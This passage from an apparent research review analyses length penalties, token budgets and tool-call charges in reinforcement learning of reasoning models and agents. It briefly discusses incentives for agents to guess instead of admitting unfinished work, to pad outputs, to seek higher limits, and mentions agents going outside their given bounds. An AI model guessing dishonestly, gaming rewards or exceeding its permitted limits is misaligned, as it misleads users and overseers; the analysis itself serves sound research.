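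L1 did much better on mathematics, where its average length was within about 3% of the request, though overshoots and undershoots cancel out in that figure. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, was 18%. On subjects outside its training, the average error was 21% for general reasoning and 41% for general knowledge. Another 500 training steps roughly halved both errors but slightly reduced accuracy when the model had a large token budget. Aggarwal and Welleck tested requests between 512 and 3,600 tokens, all inside the trained range, so these results show how the skill carries over to new subjects but not to longer or shorter lengths.

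L1 learned to fit a token limit. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points higher than the model it was trained from, which software cut off at the limit and forced to answer. A short limit still leaves less room for checking. In one example, L1 had to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers. With 512 tokens, it set up the problem correctly but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, so its answer was wrong. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and the right answer.

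Other developers have reused the method with fewer target lengths. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training on a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, because they are easier to learn than a continuous range. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training on five budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, using the exact version of the reward for about 300 steps and then the ceiling version for 100.

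### Budgets that last many turns

An agent has to spread its budget over many turns without knowing at the start how many it will need. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) compared ten budget-dependent rewards for this setting in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate simulated apps, and on BabyAI, a text-based grid world. They trained separate models for budgets measured in turns, calls to the apps' interfaces, and tokens. The prompt stated the total budget, and each later turn included the amount left.

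The main measure was how often the agent succeeded within its budget. The table gives each rule's average gap, in percentage points, to the best rule at each budget.

| Rule during training | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Slope above the budget, plus a penalty for going over that rises if the model overspends often | 2.9 |
| Rollout may continue past the budget, but then scores 0 | 3.3 |
| Linear charge from the first action, reaching 0.5 at the budget | 3.8 |
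| Any rollout over budget scores −1 | 6.0 |
| Software stops the rollout at the budget | 7.6 |
| DAPO-style slope above the budget, nothing below it | 14.0 |

This is the closest available test of a limit against a price, and the two results are similar, at 3.3 and 3.8 points. Most of the comparisons rest on one training run each, so a half-point difference means little.

Stopping rollouts at the limit did worse than letting them continue and scoring them 0, although both rules reward only success within the budget. Lamb and colleagues point out that when an agent continues, training can also discourage what it did after the limit. A cut-off removes that part of the rollout, so the agent never learns from examples of overspending. *DLER* reported a more favourable result for cut-offs, but its models were not working through many turns with a stated budget.

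The slope probably did badly because it is too gentle for this measure. A success that goes 10% over budget still gets a reward of 0.95 in training but counts as a failure in the test. Three training runs with the slope differed by about ten points at medium budgets, but all were generally worse than the only alternative that Lamb and colleagues also trained more than once.

Simply telling an agent its budget also had little effect here. Before this training, the 9B model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts. The −1 rule generally led to the best compliance, but with fewer successes. No rule led to perfect compliance at every budget, so a strict limit would still need software to enforce it.

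The trained agents also made more calls per turn when they had fewer turns, about 1.9 with a budget of 10 compared with about 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. An agent trained only on success made about one call per turn at any budget. Every agent's prompt recommended making several calls per turn. The untrained model already made about 1.45 with a budget of 15, so training on success alone seems to have weakened the habit, while training with a budget-dependent reward strengthened it somewhat. A turn budget encourages an agent to fit more into each turn, so the number of calls may not fall with the number of turns.

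The better rules kept their advantage at turn budgets outside the trained range, though the tests did not go far beyond it. The 9B model trained with budgets of 10 to 29 turns, and the tests used 4 to 36. On a harder set of AppWorld tasks, its success rate kept rising beyond 29 turns. Lamb and colleagues tested token budgets only inside the trained range. The agents also transferred to a personal-assistant benchmark that had different tools but the same Python interface.

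### Scoring stopped and finished runs separately

A model trained to be brief may give better answers at a token cut-off because it reasons better, or only because it stops sooner. Hou and colleagues showed that, when both models faced a cut-off, their 1.5B model trained for shorter reasoning matched the original on MATH500 with about half the thinking tokens. But this comparison mixes finished answers with answers forced from unfinished reasoning.

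Carlon and colleagues separated the two using gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, open models from OpenAI with a low, medium or high *effort setting*, which controls how much they reason. They stopped each high-effort run at the length where a low- or medium-effort run on the same question had finished, and made it answer. The low- and medium-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the high-effort runs that were cut short.

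To find out why, they compared runs at a fixed 512 tokens. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed between 3.4 and 15.8 points to its lead. Pairs in which both runs were still reasoning contributed between −1.0 and 3.2 points, with no clear advantage for either. Most of the early lead therefore came from finishing sooner, and high-effort runs could still be more accurate when they had time to finish.

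A different intervention did improve the unfinished reasoning. Asking Qwen3-14B to be concise and reach a usable answer early raised its accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The share of runs that had finished correctly rose from 18.2% to 31.9%, but accuracy also rose by 2.7 points among pairs in which neither run had finished. Accuracy at the deadline alone would not distinguish this case from gpt-oss.

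Finishing early can also make a model look more certain than it should be. In 21% to 36% of the completed lower-effort runs, gpt-oss gave the correct option a probability below one in ten thousand, compared with 0.2% to 11.7% of interrupted high-effort runs.

### Finish, guess or run over

Suppose an agent has used all of an 8,000-token budget. It has a 10% chance of being right if it answers now, and would have a 90% chance with another 2,000 tokens. The table leaves out any charge for the first 8,000 tokens because it is the same either way.

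| Rule | Expected reward for answering now | Expected reward for using 2,000 more tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap, or 0 for going over | 0.10 | 0 |
| −1 for going over | 0.10 | −1.00 |
| Price of 0.05 per 1,000 tokens | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Slope above the budget, as adapted by Lamb and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| L1's exact-length reward | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The first two rules favour guessing, and the others favour finishing the work. None of them gives credit for reporting that the work is incomplete, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting the work isn't finished.

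The −1 rule can also make an agent give up earlier. If an agent will either succeed within its budget or overrun it, trying beats quitting only when success is more likely than not, whereas any chance of success would make trying worthwhile if overruns scored 0. Lamb and colleagues suspect that this kind of hesitation near the limit explains why the −1 rule produced good compliance but fewer successes.

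L1's exact-length reward has the opposite problem. A model that has its answer after 500 tokens of a requested 3,000 loses 0.75 in reward if it stops there, so it gets a higher reward by padding its output.

Another option is to cut the reasoning short and let the model answer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes training in which the software interrupts the reasoning at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens with a phrase saying that time is up. Replacing these interruptions with a DAPO-style penalty on right answers did not improve results in a 16,000 GPU-hour run. Unfinished reasoning often still helps the model answer correctly. When Carlon and colleagues stopped Qwen3-14B after at most 512 tokens on the general-knowledge test, it was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50.4% with no reasoning and 76.8% when it always finished.

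A hard cap can also give an agent a reason to seek a higher limit, as some agents have done after reaching one. In the last example, permission to use 2,000 more tokens would raise the agent's expected reward from 0.10 to 0.90. Under the price, that permission is worth nothing, because the agent can already use the tokens and accept the deduction from its reward.

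## What happens when harder problems are charged less?

A uniform penalty per token can be too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones, Peng and colleagues argue. Suppose every rollout loses 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. On an easy problem, the model has the right answer after 500 tokens and then spends 2,500 more on unnecessary checks, which lower its reward by 0.125. On a hard problem, an attempt takes 12,000 tokens and succeeds half the time, so its expected reward is 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 and the model does better by giving up. With a penalty of 0.02, the expected reward for the hard attempt rises to 0.26, but the unnecessary checks on the easy problem lower the reward by only 0.05.

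A uniform charge per token makes sense if every right answer is worth the same. In that case it also makes sense to give up on the hard problem, because 12,000 tokens would be enough to answer 24 problems like the easy one. Developers who charge less on hard problems are in effect deciding that right answers there are worth more. Cutting the charge to a seventh changes the trade-off in the same way as making a right answer worth seven points instead of one.

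### Scaling the price by how often the model succeeds

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, proposed the Adaptive Length Penalty, which estimates difficulty from the rollouts that training already produces:

reward = correct − β × length × max(share solved, 1/K)

K is the number of rollouts for the prompt, and β is the price per token on a prompt that the model always solves. The floor of 1/K keeps a small charge on prompts it never solves. With eight rollouts and β at 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, the charges are:

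| Rollouts that solve the prompt | Price per 1,000 tokens | Charge for 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 8 | 0.044 | 0.35 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
| 0 of 8 | 0.006 | 0.05 |

The same reasoning receives a penalty seven times as large on the easier prompt. The penalty rate for a given prompt also rises during training if the model gets better at solving it.

Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B this way for 100 steps and tested it with a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer.

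| Benchmark | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 81%; 80% | 2,326; 646 | 72% |
| OlympiadBench | 47%; 51% | 3,309; 2,107 | 36% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 22%; 24% | 3,906; 2,254 | 42% |

When the problems from the three benchmarks were pooled and ranked by how often each model solved them, the trained model used only 21% of its tokens on the easiest half. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, compared with 2.41 times as many for the original model. Within MATH-500, the trained model's responses ranged from about 500 tokens on the easiest problems to nearly 3,000 on the hardest.

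Average length fell on AIME too, so hard problems mostly lost a smaller share of their tokens, although Xiang and colleagues describe the result as moving saved tokens to difficult problems. A model trained with Arora and Zanette's reward reached a ratio of 4.57 with no adjustment for the solve rate, perhaps because that reward already compares each answer with others to the same prompt. L1-Exact, which is trained to match the length the user requests, had a ratio of 1.01.

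The small size of β also makes it less clear what caused the change. Xiang and colleagues set it to one ten-millionth per token, which would shrink the charges in the example from 0.35 and 0.05 to 0.0007 and 0.0001. Charges this small have little effect next to a full point for correctness. They matter mainly when all the rollouts in a group are right or all are wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation then cancels β. Easy prompts produce more all-right groups, so a uniform charge of the same size would also have shortened easy answers most. Xiang and colleagues compared their model with other published models but did not train one with that uniform charge.

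In a related test on the 1.5B DeepSeek model, reducing β tenfold raised the average length on MATH-500 from 679 to 1,063 tokens, still far below the original 2,804. That run also allowed only 4,096 tokens during training. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) warns that a short training window may itself lead a model to write less, whatever the length reward.

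### Does accuracy on hard problems hold?

The 4,096-token limit makes the AIME result hard to interpret. The original model averaged 3,906 tokens there, so the limit must have cut off most of its attempts. The trained model may have scored higher simply because it finished more often.

Peng and colleagues provide a better test, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. They also multiply the length charge by the share of correct answers, but they compare correct answers only with each other and do not divide the advantage by the group's standard deviation. Removing only the multiplier gave these results for the 1.5B DeepSeek model, with accuracy first and average tokens second.

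| Version | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 85.0%; 4,662 | 21.9%; 12,158 |
| Same price for every problem | 86.3%; 3,044 | 21.9%; 8,992 |
| Price scaled by the share of right answers | 86.2%; 3,248 | 26.5%; 9,616 |

On AIME, the model used about 600 more tokens per problem with the scaled penalty than with the uniform one, and its accuracy was 4.6 points higher. On MATH500, it used 200 more tokens with no real difference in accuracy. The AIME gap may be partly luck, since it is only about 22 of 480 attempts. When Peng and colleagues tried three strengths of the scaled penalty in another comparison, AIME scores ranged from 23.1% to 24.9%, all below the 26.5% in the first comparison but above the score with the uniform penalty.

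With DeepScaleR, a model already trained with reinforcement learning, the scaled penalty cut tokens by 60% on the easy GSM8K problems without reducing accuracy. On AIME, it cut tokens by 26%, and accuracy fell from 31.1% to 29.8%. A plain linear penalty cut slightly fewer tokens on AIME and lowered accuracy to 27.5%. Scaling the penalty therefore seems to preserve most of the accuracy on hard problems, though perhaps not all of it.

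The GSM8K results also help explain why the plain penalty did so much harm on easy problems. The scaled method applies nearly the full penalty to them, yet the 1.5B DeepSeek model kept 85.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% under the plain penalty. A heavy penalty on easy problems is therefore not harmful in itself, and the damage probably came from how training turned the penalty into advantages.

Most of this evidence comes from small models. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) also penalises long reasoning more on easy questions and reports higher accuracy and shorter responses in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

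### Letting one price follow accuracy

Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, use a single price for all problems and change it as training proceeds. Their method, A-DLP, updates the price after each step:

new price = old price + η × (batch accuracy − reference accuracy)

Su and Cardie set the reference to 0.62, roughly the accuracy of DeepScaleR-1.5B before training, and set both η and the starting penalty weight to 0.001. If accuracy stays at 0.52, the penalty weight falls by 0.0001 per step and reaches its minimum of zero after ten steps.

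In Su and Cardie's main run, the token penalty rose for about 50 steps and was back to zero by about step 100. Responses to the training problems shrank from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the final model used less than half as many tokens as the original and lost less than four points of accuracy. When they kept the penalty fixed instead, both length and accuracy collapsed after about 100 steps.

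The method requires a good estimate of the reference accuracy. With a reference of 0.7, the penalty fell to zero within ten steps and the model saved little. With 0.5, the penalty rose until about step 120, and when accuracy dropped below the reference, the penalty fell too slowly to prevent a collapse. Setting η too low caused the same problem.

A-DLP responds only to average accuracy, so it could let the model fail more hard problems as long as it solves more easy ones. Correct and incorrect responses both became more than 55% shorter, and correct ones remained about half as long as incorrect ones. Incorrect answers come disproportionately from hard problems, so this looks more like even shortening across easy and hard problems than the pattern Xiang and colleagues found.

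*LEASH* (2026) adjusts the penalty according to response length instead, raising it when responses are longer than a target and lowering it when they are shorter. Responses became 60% shorter on average, including on coding and instruction-following tasks, although the training tasks were mathematical.

### Waiting until the model is right

In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue that a length penalty does most harm early in training, when the model still needs to try long solutions. When they applied the Kimi k1.5 length reward from the start of training on logic puzzles, responses quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable. Their "lazy" penalty applies to a rollout only if its answer is correct, it exceeds the shortest correct rollout in its group by more than a set number of tokens, and the batch's accuracy is within a set margin of the best so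 far.

For the logic puzzles, these margins are 200 tokens and five percentage points. If the right answers to a puzzle have 600, 750 and 1,400 tokens, only the 1,400-token answer loses reward. A puzzle that the model gets right only once incurs no charge, so the hardest puzzles are usually exempt even though the formula doesn't measure difficulty. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) uses a more explicit rule, which charges nothing for length until a group's accuracy reaches a threshold and increases the charge after that.

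The puzzles involved two to eight people and became harder as the number of people grew. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on them with several rewards.

| Reward | Two people | Eight people | Average accuracy | Final average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | 82% | 70% | 79% | 2,632 |
| Arora and Zanette's penalty throughout | 76% | 51% | 68% | 843 |
| Lazy penalty | 97% | 87% | 93% | 535 |

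Arora and Zanette's penalty lowered accuracy by 6 points on the easiest puzzles and 19 on the hardest. The lazy penalty raised accuracy on both, and also shortened rollouts during training by 40% on average, which reduces the compute needed for training. The 14-point gain in average accuracy is much larger than any in the mathematics experiments. In three mathematics set-ups, the lazy penalty shortened final responses by between 20% and 45% and changed average accuracy by between −0.1 and +1.7 points. On AIME 2024 it was level in one set-up and ahead by only one or two of 30 questions in the others, so it is safer to conclude only that it did no visible harm there.

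### Charging parts of the reasoning differently

A response can contain both wasted tokens and necessary steps, whether the problem is hard or easy. *APR* therefore penalizes only the text a model writes after its answer stops changing. In the 1.5B DeepSeek model's responses to MATH500, the first complete answer matched the final one about 96% of the time. Across several models and benchmarks, nearly 45% of the reasoning came after that point. APR shortened responses by 52.8% in the 1.5B model and 56.7% in the 7B model while accuracy rose.

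Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, started from a method that already penalises some tokens in correct answers and varied the charge by type of passage. A small text classifier labels each passage as reasoning, execution of a calculation, revision, or a mixture. The existing charge is multiplied by 0.9 for reasoning and by 1.1 for a passage that exactly repeats an earlier sentence. Execution and revision receive the full charge, and a mixed passage receives the average of the charges for its labels.

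Across 1,379 questions in mathematics and science, average length fell from 7,188 tokens to 6,963, or 3.13%, while accuracy stayed at 62.07%. This saving is in addition to the existing penalty's, so it isn't comparable with the figures for *APR*. The share of questions with at least one right answer in 16 attempts rose from 86.1% to 87.7%. Among the harder tests, scores rose by one point on AIME 2024 but fell by 0.4 points on AIME 2025 and by 1.4 points on a set of graduate-level science questions.

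The cause of the shorter responses is unclear. Charging 10% more for exact repetition, with no other change, saved only ten tokens. The rest of the scheme consists of discounts, which we would expect to lengthen responses, if anything. The discounts may have shortened responses by raising the relative charge for the remaining passages, or the change may be ordinary variation between training runs, which the paper's confidence intervals do not cover. The classifier is also poor at recognising revision, and found only 27 of 62 such passages in one test.

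### A price on tokens or a habit of brevity

A model could write less because it has learned to use tokens only where they raise its chance of success, or because it has acquired a general preference for using fewer. Xiang and colleagues' results fit the first explanation better. A general preference would probably have shortened easy and hard answers in similar proportions, leaving the ratio between their lengths near 2.41, but the ratio more than doubled. Peng and colleagues' model also kept more tokens on AIME, where they seemed to help, than it did under a uniform penalty. Both models behave as though tokens are a means to a right answer and justify the penalty only on some problems.

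The model may behave this way without calculating what it will be charged. When it meets a new problem, it sees neither the charge nor its past success rate, and may only recognise features of problems on which long reasoning increased its reward during training. Other results look more like habit. Su and Cardie's model kept its responses short for about 300 steps after the charge had fallen to about zero, although small fluctuations in the charge may still have discouraged long responses. The model in *LEASH* also gave shorter responses on tasks where it had never been charged for tokens. A direct test would be to raise the reward for a right answer and check whether the model reasons for longer, but none of these experiments did this.

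The distinction matters for resources in general. A model that prefers to use less should remain frugal even when a large amount of compute would help, but a model that has learned to use compute where it helps should use that amount whenever the gain exceeds the penalty, and nothing in this training makes it value compute less.

These methods also charge least on the tasks that the model usually fails. With the 16 rollouts that Xiang and colleagues used, a prompt the model never solves gets a sixteenth of the full penalty, and Peng and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues apply no length penalty there. In Xiang and colleagues' method, dividing by the standard deviation may cancel the reduction, since the shortest failure still gets the highest advantage. Where the reduction does take effect, an agent stuck on a task faces almost no penalty for further attempts, and some agents have also gone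 outside the bounds they were given when faced with tasks that had no permitted solution.

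## Do charges for tool calls make agents efficient, or make them guess?

A model that reasons more briefly about a mathematics problem still has all the information it started with, but an agent that skips a web search may have to guess at a fact it can't work out by reasoning. A charge for tool calls therefore penalizes gathering information, and whether a call is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to be right without it.

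### When a search is worth its price

Suppose a model answers one kind of factual question correctly 55% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after one search. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and searching subtracts a fixed charge whether or not the answer is right. With a charge of 0.10, searching earns 0.70 on average, more than the 0.55 from answering from memory. With a charge of 0.30, searching earns only 0.50, so answering from memory earns more. The break-even charge is 0.25, the amount by which the search raises the chance of being right.

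*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) charges for each search by multiplying the reward by a discount, so searching doesn't lower the reward for a wrong answer, which is already zero. The agent should then search if its chance of being right after searching, times the discount, is at least its chance of being right from memory. In this example, guessing is better only if a search reduces the reward for a right answer by more than 31%.

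Both calculations treat all the questions alike. Suppose instead that the model knows half of them and doesn't know the other half. From memory, it is right on 95% of the questions it knows and 15% of those it doesn't. After a search, it is right on 80% of each kind, because search results sometimes mislead it.

| What the agent does | Accuracy | Searches per question | Average reward at 0.10 | Average reward at 0.30 |
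|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers from memory | 55% | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Always searches | 80% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Searches only for what it doesn't know | 87.5% | 0.5 | 0.825 | 0.725 |

An agent that can tell the two kinds of question apart does best at both charges, and it still searches when the charge is 0.30. Without that ability, an agent has to treat every question the same way, so raising the charge to 0.30 makes it switch from always searching to never searching.

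The model may also overestimate how reliable its memory is. If it estimates a 75% chance of answering correctly from memory when the true figure is 55%, a charge of 0.10 makes guessing look better than searching (0.75 against 0.70), although searching would really earn 0.15 more. Without the charge it would search, since 80% is higher than 75%. Reinforcement learning uses the rewards that rollouts actually earn, so it should correct this error on average, but it is less likely to teach the model which particular questions it has misjudged.

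Ding and colleagues measured how large such errors can be on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy was 0.618 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple correction, fitted to a separate set of answers, reduced the gap to 0.029. They argue that long training would teach a model individual facts more readily than it would teach the model to correct its confidence. The small model Qwen3-8B could follow the best policy in a simple guessing game when it was given the probabilities, which suggests that the hard part is knowing them. To address this, they put the corrected estimate in the prompt before the agent decides.

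Models trained without a charge also seem bad at judging when they need tools. To estimate how well a model could do without them, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,024 tool-free answers to each of a set of mathematics problems in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*. The model's accuracy without tools had little to do with how often it called them. Qwen3-8B made 2.2 calls per problem on those it usually got right without tools, and often made none on those it got right less than 20% of the time.

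Zeng and colleagues sorted the grade-school math problems of GSM8K into easy and hard by how six large models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, scored on them without tools. When given tools, the models made 0.53 tool calls per easy problem and 0.58 per hard one. With tools, their accuracy fell from 93.2% to 86.4% on the easy problems and rose from 16.4% to 46.0% on the hard ones. Part of both changes is probably regression to the mean, because the problems were sorted by the models' scores without tools.

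Rewarding only correct answers increased the number of tool-call turns by 65% over one training run. A reward that also counted efficiency cut calls by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. But more calls aren't always wasteful. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, gave a model a calculator for puzzles that required combining numbers to reach a target. Training rewarded only the final answer, and calls rose from below one per rollout to about one while accuracy rose from 35.8% to 66.0%.

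### How developers set the charge

One of the first tool charges for reinforcement learning was OTC, which Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*. It multiplies the reward for correctness by a factor that falls with each call. In the simpler of two versions, with a limit of four searches, the factor for m searches is cos(πm ÷ (2m + 4)):

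| Searches | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right answer | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Wrong answers always earn 0, so the model in the first example should search once, for an expected reward of 0.80 × 0.87 = 0.69. A second search would have to raise its accuracy from 80% to 98% to be worthwhile. On a harder question, where the model has a 20% chance of answering correctly after one search, a second search only needs to raise that chance to about 25%.

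Wang and colleagues multiply the score for correctness by the score for making few tool calls because, when they added the two, the model raised its reward by calling less without giving right answers. For example, if a search raises the chance of success from 5% to 15%, adding the scores gives 1.05 for guessing and 1.02 for searching, which favors guessing. Multiplying them gives 0.05 and 0.13, which favors searching.

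The second version of OTC compares each rollout with the fewest calls that have produced a right answer to the same question. Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also use this record, and charge only for searches beyond it:

reward = 0.5 × answer score + 0.5 × e^(−0.75 × extra searches)

The second half applies only to right answers. If one search has been enough before, a right answer earns 1.00 after one search, 0.74 after two and 0.61 after three.

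The weakness of this rule is that a lucky guess can set the record for fewest calls. If a model has a 15% chance of answering from memory, there is an 86% chance that at least one of 12 attempts from memory succeeds. From then on, every search on that question counts as extra, and a right answer after one search earns 0.74. An agent that is right 80% of the time after one search would then earn slightly more on average by guessing if its guesses were right 60% of the time. Fang and Sun (2026) worry in *AdaTIR* about the opposite error, in which even the fewest calls in a group are more than the question needs, so the redundant ones persist.

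A third approach allows some slack. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, trained agents on simulated services such as banks, calendars and shops, where each task came with a list of the calls it required. The budget is half as large again as that list, rounded up, so a four-call task allows six calls. Beyond the budget,

penalty = 0.075 × (calls − budget) ÷ budget

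An agent that makes twelve calls on the four-call task loses 0.075. Skipping one of the four required steps loses 0.125 in another part of the reward, so an unsure agent has good reason to make another call. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results on BFCL Multi-Turn, which tests chained tool calls, and τ²-bench, which tests customer service.

| Calls allowed on a four-call task | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench |
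|---|---|---|
| Six | 29.0% | 28.6% |
| Four | 22.4% | 25.5% |
| No penalty for extra calls | 25.0% | 28.5% |

The tight budget did worse than no penalty. Some calls outside the required list seem to help the agent work out what to do, and a budget without slack discourages them. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the same agent's BFCL score fell by 6.4 points when a different model wrote the training data, with no change to the reward. Abdelaziz and colleagues report accuracy but not the number of calls saved. However, the penalty shrank towards zero during training in three of their four models, which means calls over the budget became rarer.

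### What the charges saved

In each row below, the first figure is for an agent trained without the charge and the second is for one trained with it. OTC measures accuracy by exact matches, LightSearcher by a language model's ratings, and AdaTIR by correct solutions. Natural Questions contains questions people typed into a search engine, and HotpotQA contains questions that need facts from several documents.

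| Charge and model size | Test | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTC, 3B | Natural Questions | 1.74; 1.01 | 40.3%; 35.5% |
| OTC, 7B | Natural Questions | 3.28; 1.04 | 44.9%; 44.6% |
| OTC, 7B | HotpotQA | 3.74; 1.46 | 38.0%; 38.3% |
| LightSearcher's charge alone, 7B | HotpotQA | 2.16; 1.03 | 63.1%; 58.1% |
| LightSearcher's charge with written guidance, 7B | HotpotQA | 2.06; 1.62 | 65.3%; 64.2% |
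| AdaTIR, 7B | GSM8K | 0.83; 0.02 | 91.0%; 92.8% |
| AdaTIR, 7B | AIME 2024 | 2.02; 1.45 | 33.8%; 37.1% |

The larger OTC agent made 68% fewer searches on Natural Questions than its uncharged counterpart, with almost no loss of accuracy. The one search it usually made still helped, since a model of the same size trained without search scored only 27.0%. The two agents got somewhat different questions right, though. Only the charged agent was correct on 6.5% of the questions, and only the uncharged agent was correct on 6.9%.

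The smaller agent lost almost five points, but its size may not be the cause. The second version of OTC, which also used a different training algorithm, raised the same model's accuracy from 40.4% to 44.4% with 29% fewer searches. Some agents still searched more than once under the charge. On MuSiQue, whose questions need several linked facts, the 7B agent averaged 1.94 searches, down from 4.29, and its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 15.2%.

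LightSearcher comes closest to showing that a charge can make an agent guess. Besides charging for searches, the full method adds a summary of what worked in earlier attempts and a successful example to the training prompts. The resulting agent made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an agent trained without a charge. When Lan and colleagues removed the added text and kept the charge, searches halved and accuracy fell by five points. With the text, the charge lowered accuracy by only about one point but also reduced searches by much less. This suggests that a charge makes an agent skip searches it needs unless the agent has also learned how to search well.

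Another hint comes from MuSiQue, the hardest of their four tests, where LightSearcher averaged 1.26 searches on questions it got wrong and 1.34 on those it got right. ReSearch searched more on the questions it got wrong. Lan and colleagues suggest that LightSearcher stops early when a question is very difficult. Training applies no search charge to wrong answers, so the agent would have to learn this habit from questions it can answer. The difference is small, however, and on the other three tests LightSearcher searched more when it was wrong.

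The mathematics results look different because a model can replace a calculator with its own reasoning. Fang and Sun charge for tool calls only when the answer is right and more than a fifth of the answers in its group are right. They also limit the charge's effect on the advantage, so that a right answer with many calls is still reinforced when other answers in the group are wrong. Their agent almost stopped using tools on GSM8K and became slightly more accurate. With tools switched off, it scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the uncharged agent, so it had learned to do more of the reasoning itself. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, which may be why calls fall almost to zero on easy arithmetic but stay near one on factual questions.

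A charge could also depend on whether each call helped. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors*, count a call as useful if the model's next words become more predictable after the tool returns its result. They multiply the answer score by the share of calls that were useful. A right answer therefore keeps its full score if its only search was useful, and earns 0.75 if three of its four calls were.

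Compared with training on answers alone, this reduced Qwen2.5-7B's calls from 1.97 to 1.64 per question and its average accuracy from 38.9% to 37.8%. The paper's reported saving of 72% is the difference in calls between the baselines and the new method, divided by the new method's number. Dividing by the baselines' number gives about 41%, and those baselines include models with no reinforcement learning. The measure would also count a false web page as useful if it convinced the model.

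### Charges that come too early

A model may search badly early in training. Suppose that searching raises its accuracy only from 20% to 25% at first, but could raise it to 60% with practice. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a search deducts 0.10, searching earns 0.15 on average and guessing earns 0.20. Training therefore makes searches rarer, which gives the model less practice. Once no rollout in a group contains a search, training has no searches to reinforce, even though a skilled search would earn 0.50 on average.

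Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning When Not to Act* that strong early charges can lead agents to avoid tools in this way, and they name OTC as a method at risk. They offer little direct evidence for this. When they varied the strength of their own charge, a moderate one improved accuracy and very large ones reduced it, with similar results across a broad range of strengths. But their charge is designed to start weak, so the comparison doesn't test a strong early one. The OTC agents that Wang and colleagues trained still searched about once per question, so the charge had not made them avoid tools. The danger is still plausible, because an early length penalty made accuracy unstable in Yuan and colleagues' logic-puzzle experiments.

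The remedy that Chen, Tang and colleagues propose has two parts. They switch off the tools in at least two of the 16 rollouts for each question, which shows whether the model can manage without them. They then multiply the reward by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−extra calls)

where d is the share of rollouts that fail, and extra calls are those beyond the fewest in any right answer. If 14 of 16 rollouts succeed, a right answer with two extra calls keeps 24% of its reward. If only two succeed, it keeps 89%. Most rollouts fail early in training, so the charge is weak while the model is learning to use its tools and grows as the model improves.

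On HotpotQA, this charge reduced searches from 3.49 to 1.99 per question and raised exact matches from 39.0% to 42.5%, with the rest of the method unchanged. Across four sets of factual questions, the full method averaged 2.08 calls per question, compared with 2.87 for ordinary training on correctness, and was also more accurate. It did not reduce calls on mathematics, where both agents made about one. Chen, Tang and colleagues did not test the charge without the tool-free rollouts, so it isn't clear how much the rollouts contribute.

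*Act Wisely* (Yan et al., 2026) separates the training signals for accuracy and efficiency, so the agent first learns to do the task and later learns to do it efficiently. The resulting agent, which works with both images and text, reportedly makes far fewer tool calls and is more accurate.

### Confident mistakes and "I don't know"

The tests above give 0 both for admitting to lack an answer and for inventing one, so a lower score can't be used to tell which an agent did. No published experiment seems to vary a tool charge and measure how often the agent makes confident mistakes, how well its confidence matches its accuracy, or how often it declines to answer. An agent could keep the same accuracy under a charge while its mistakes became harder to spot, for example because it no longer looked up a source that would have contradicted its answer.

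*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents to decline, adding replies such as "not enough information" to their possible outputs. It does this because the usual reward only distinguishes right from wrong and so, as with token budgets, favours guessing over admitting ignorance. The table shows what would change if "I don't know" earned a reward of 0.30 and each search subtracted 0.10.

| Chance of being right, from memory and after a search | Guess | Search, then answer | "I don't know" |
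|---|---|---|---|
| 55%; 80% | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
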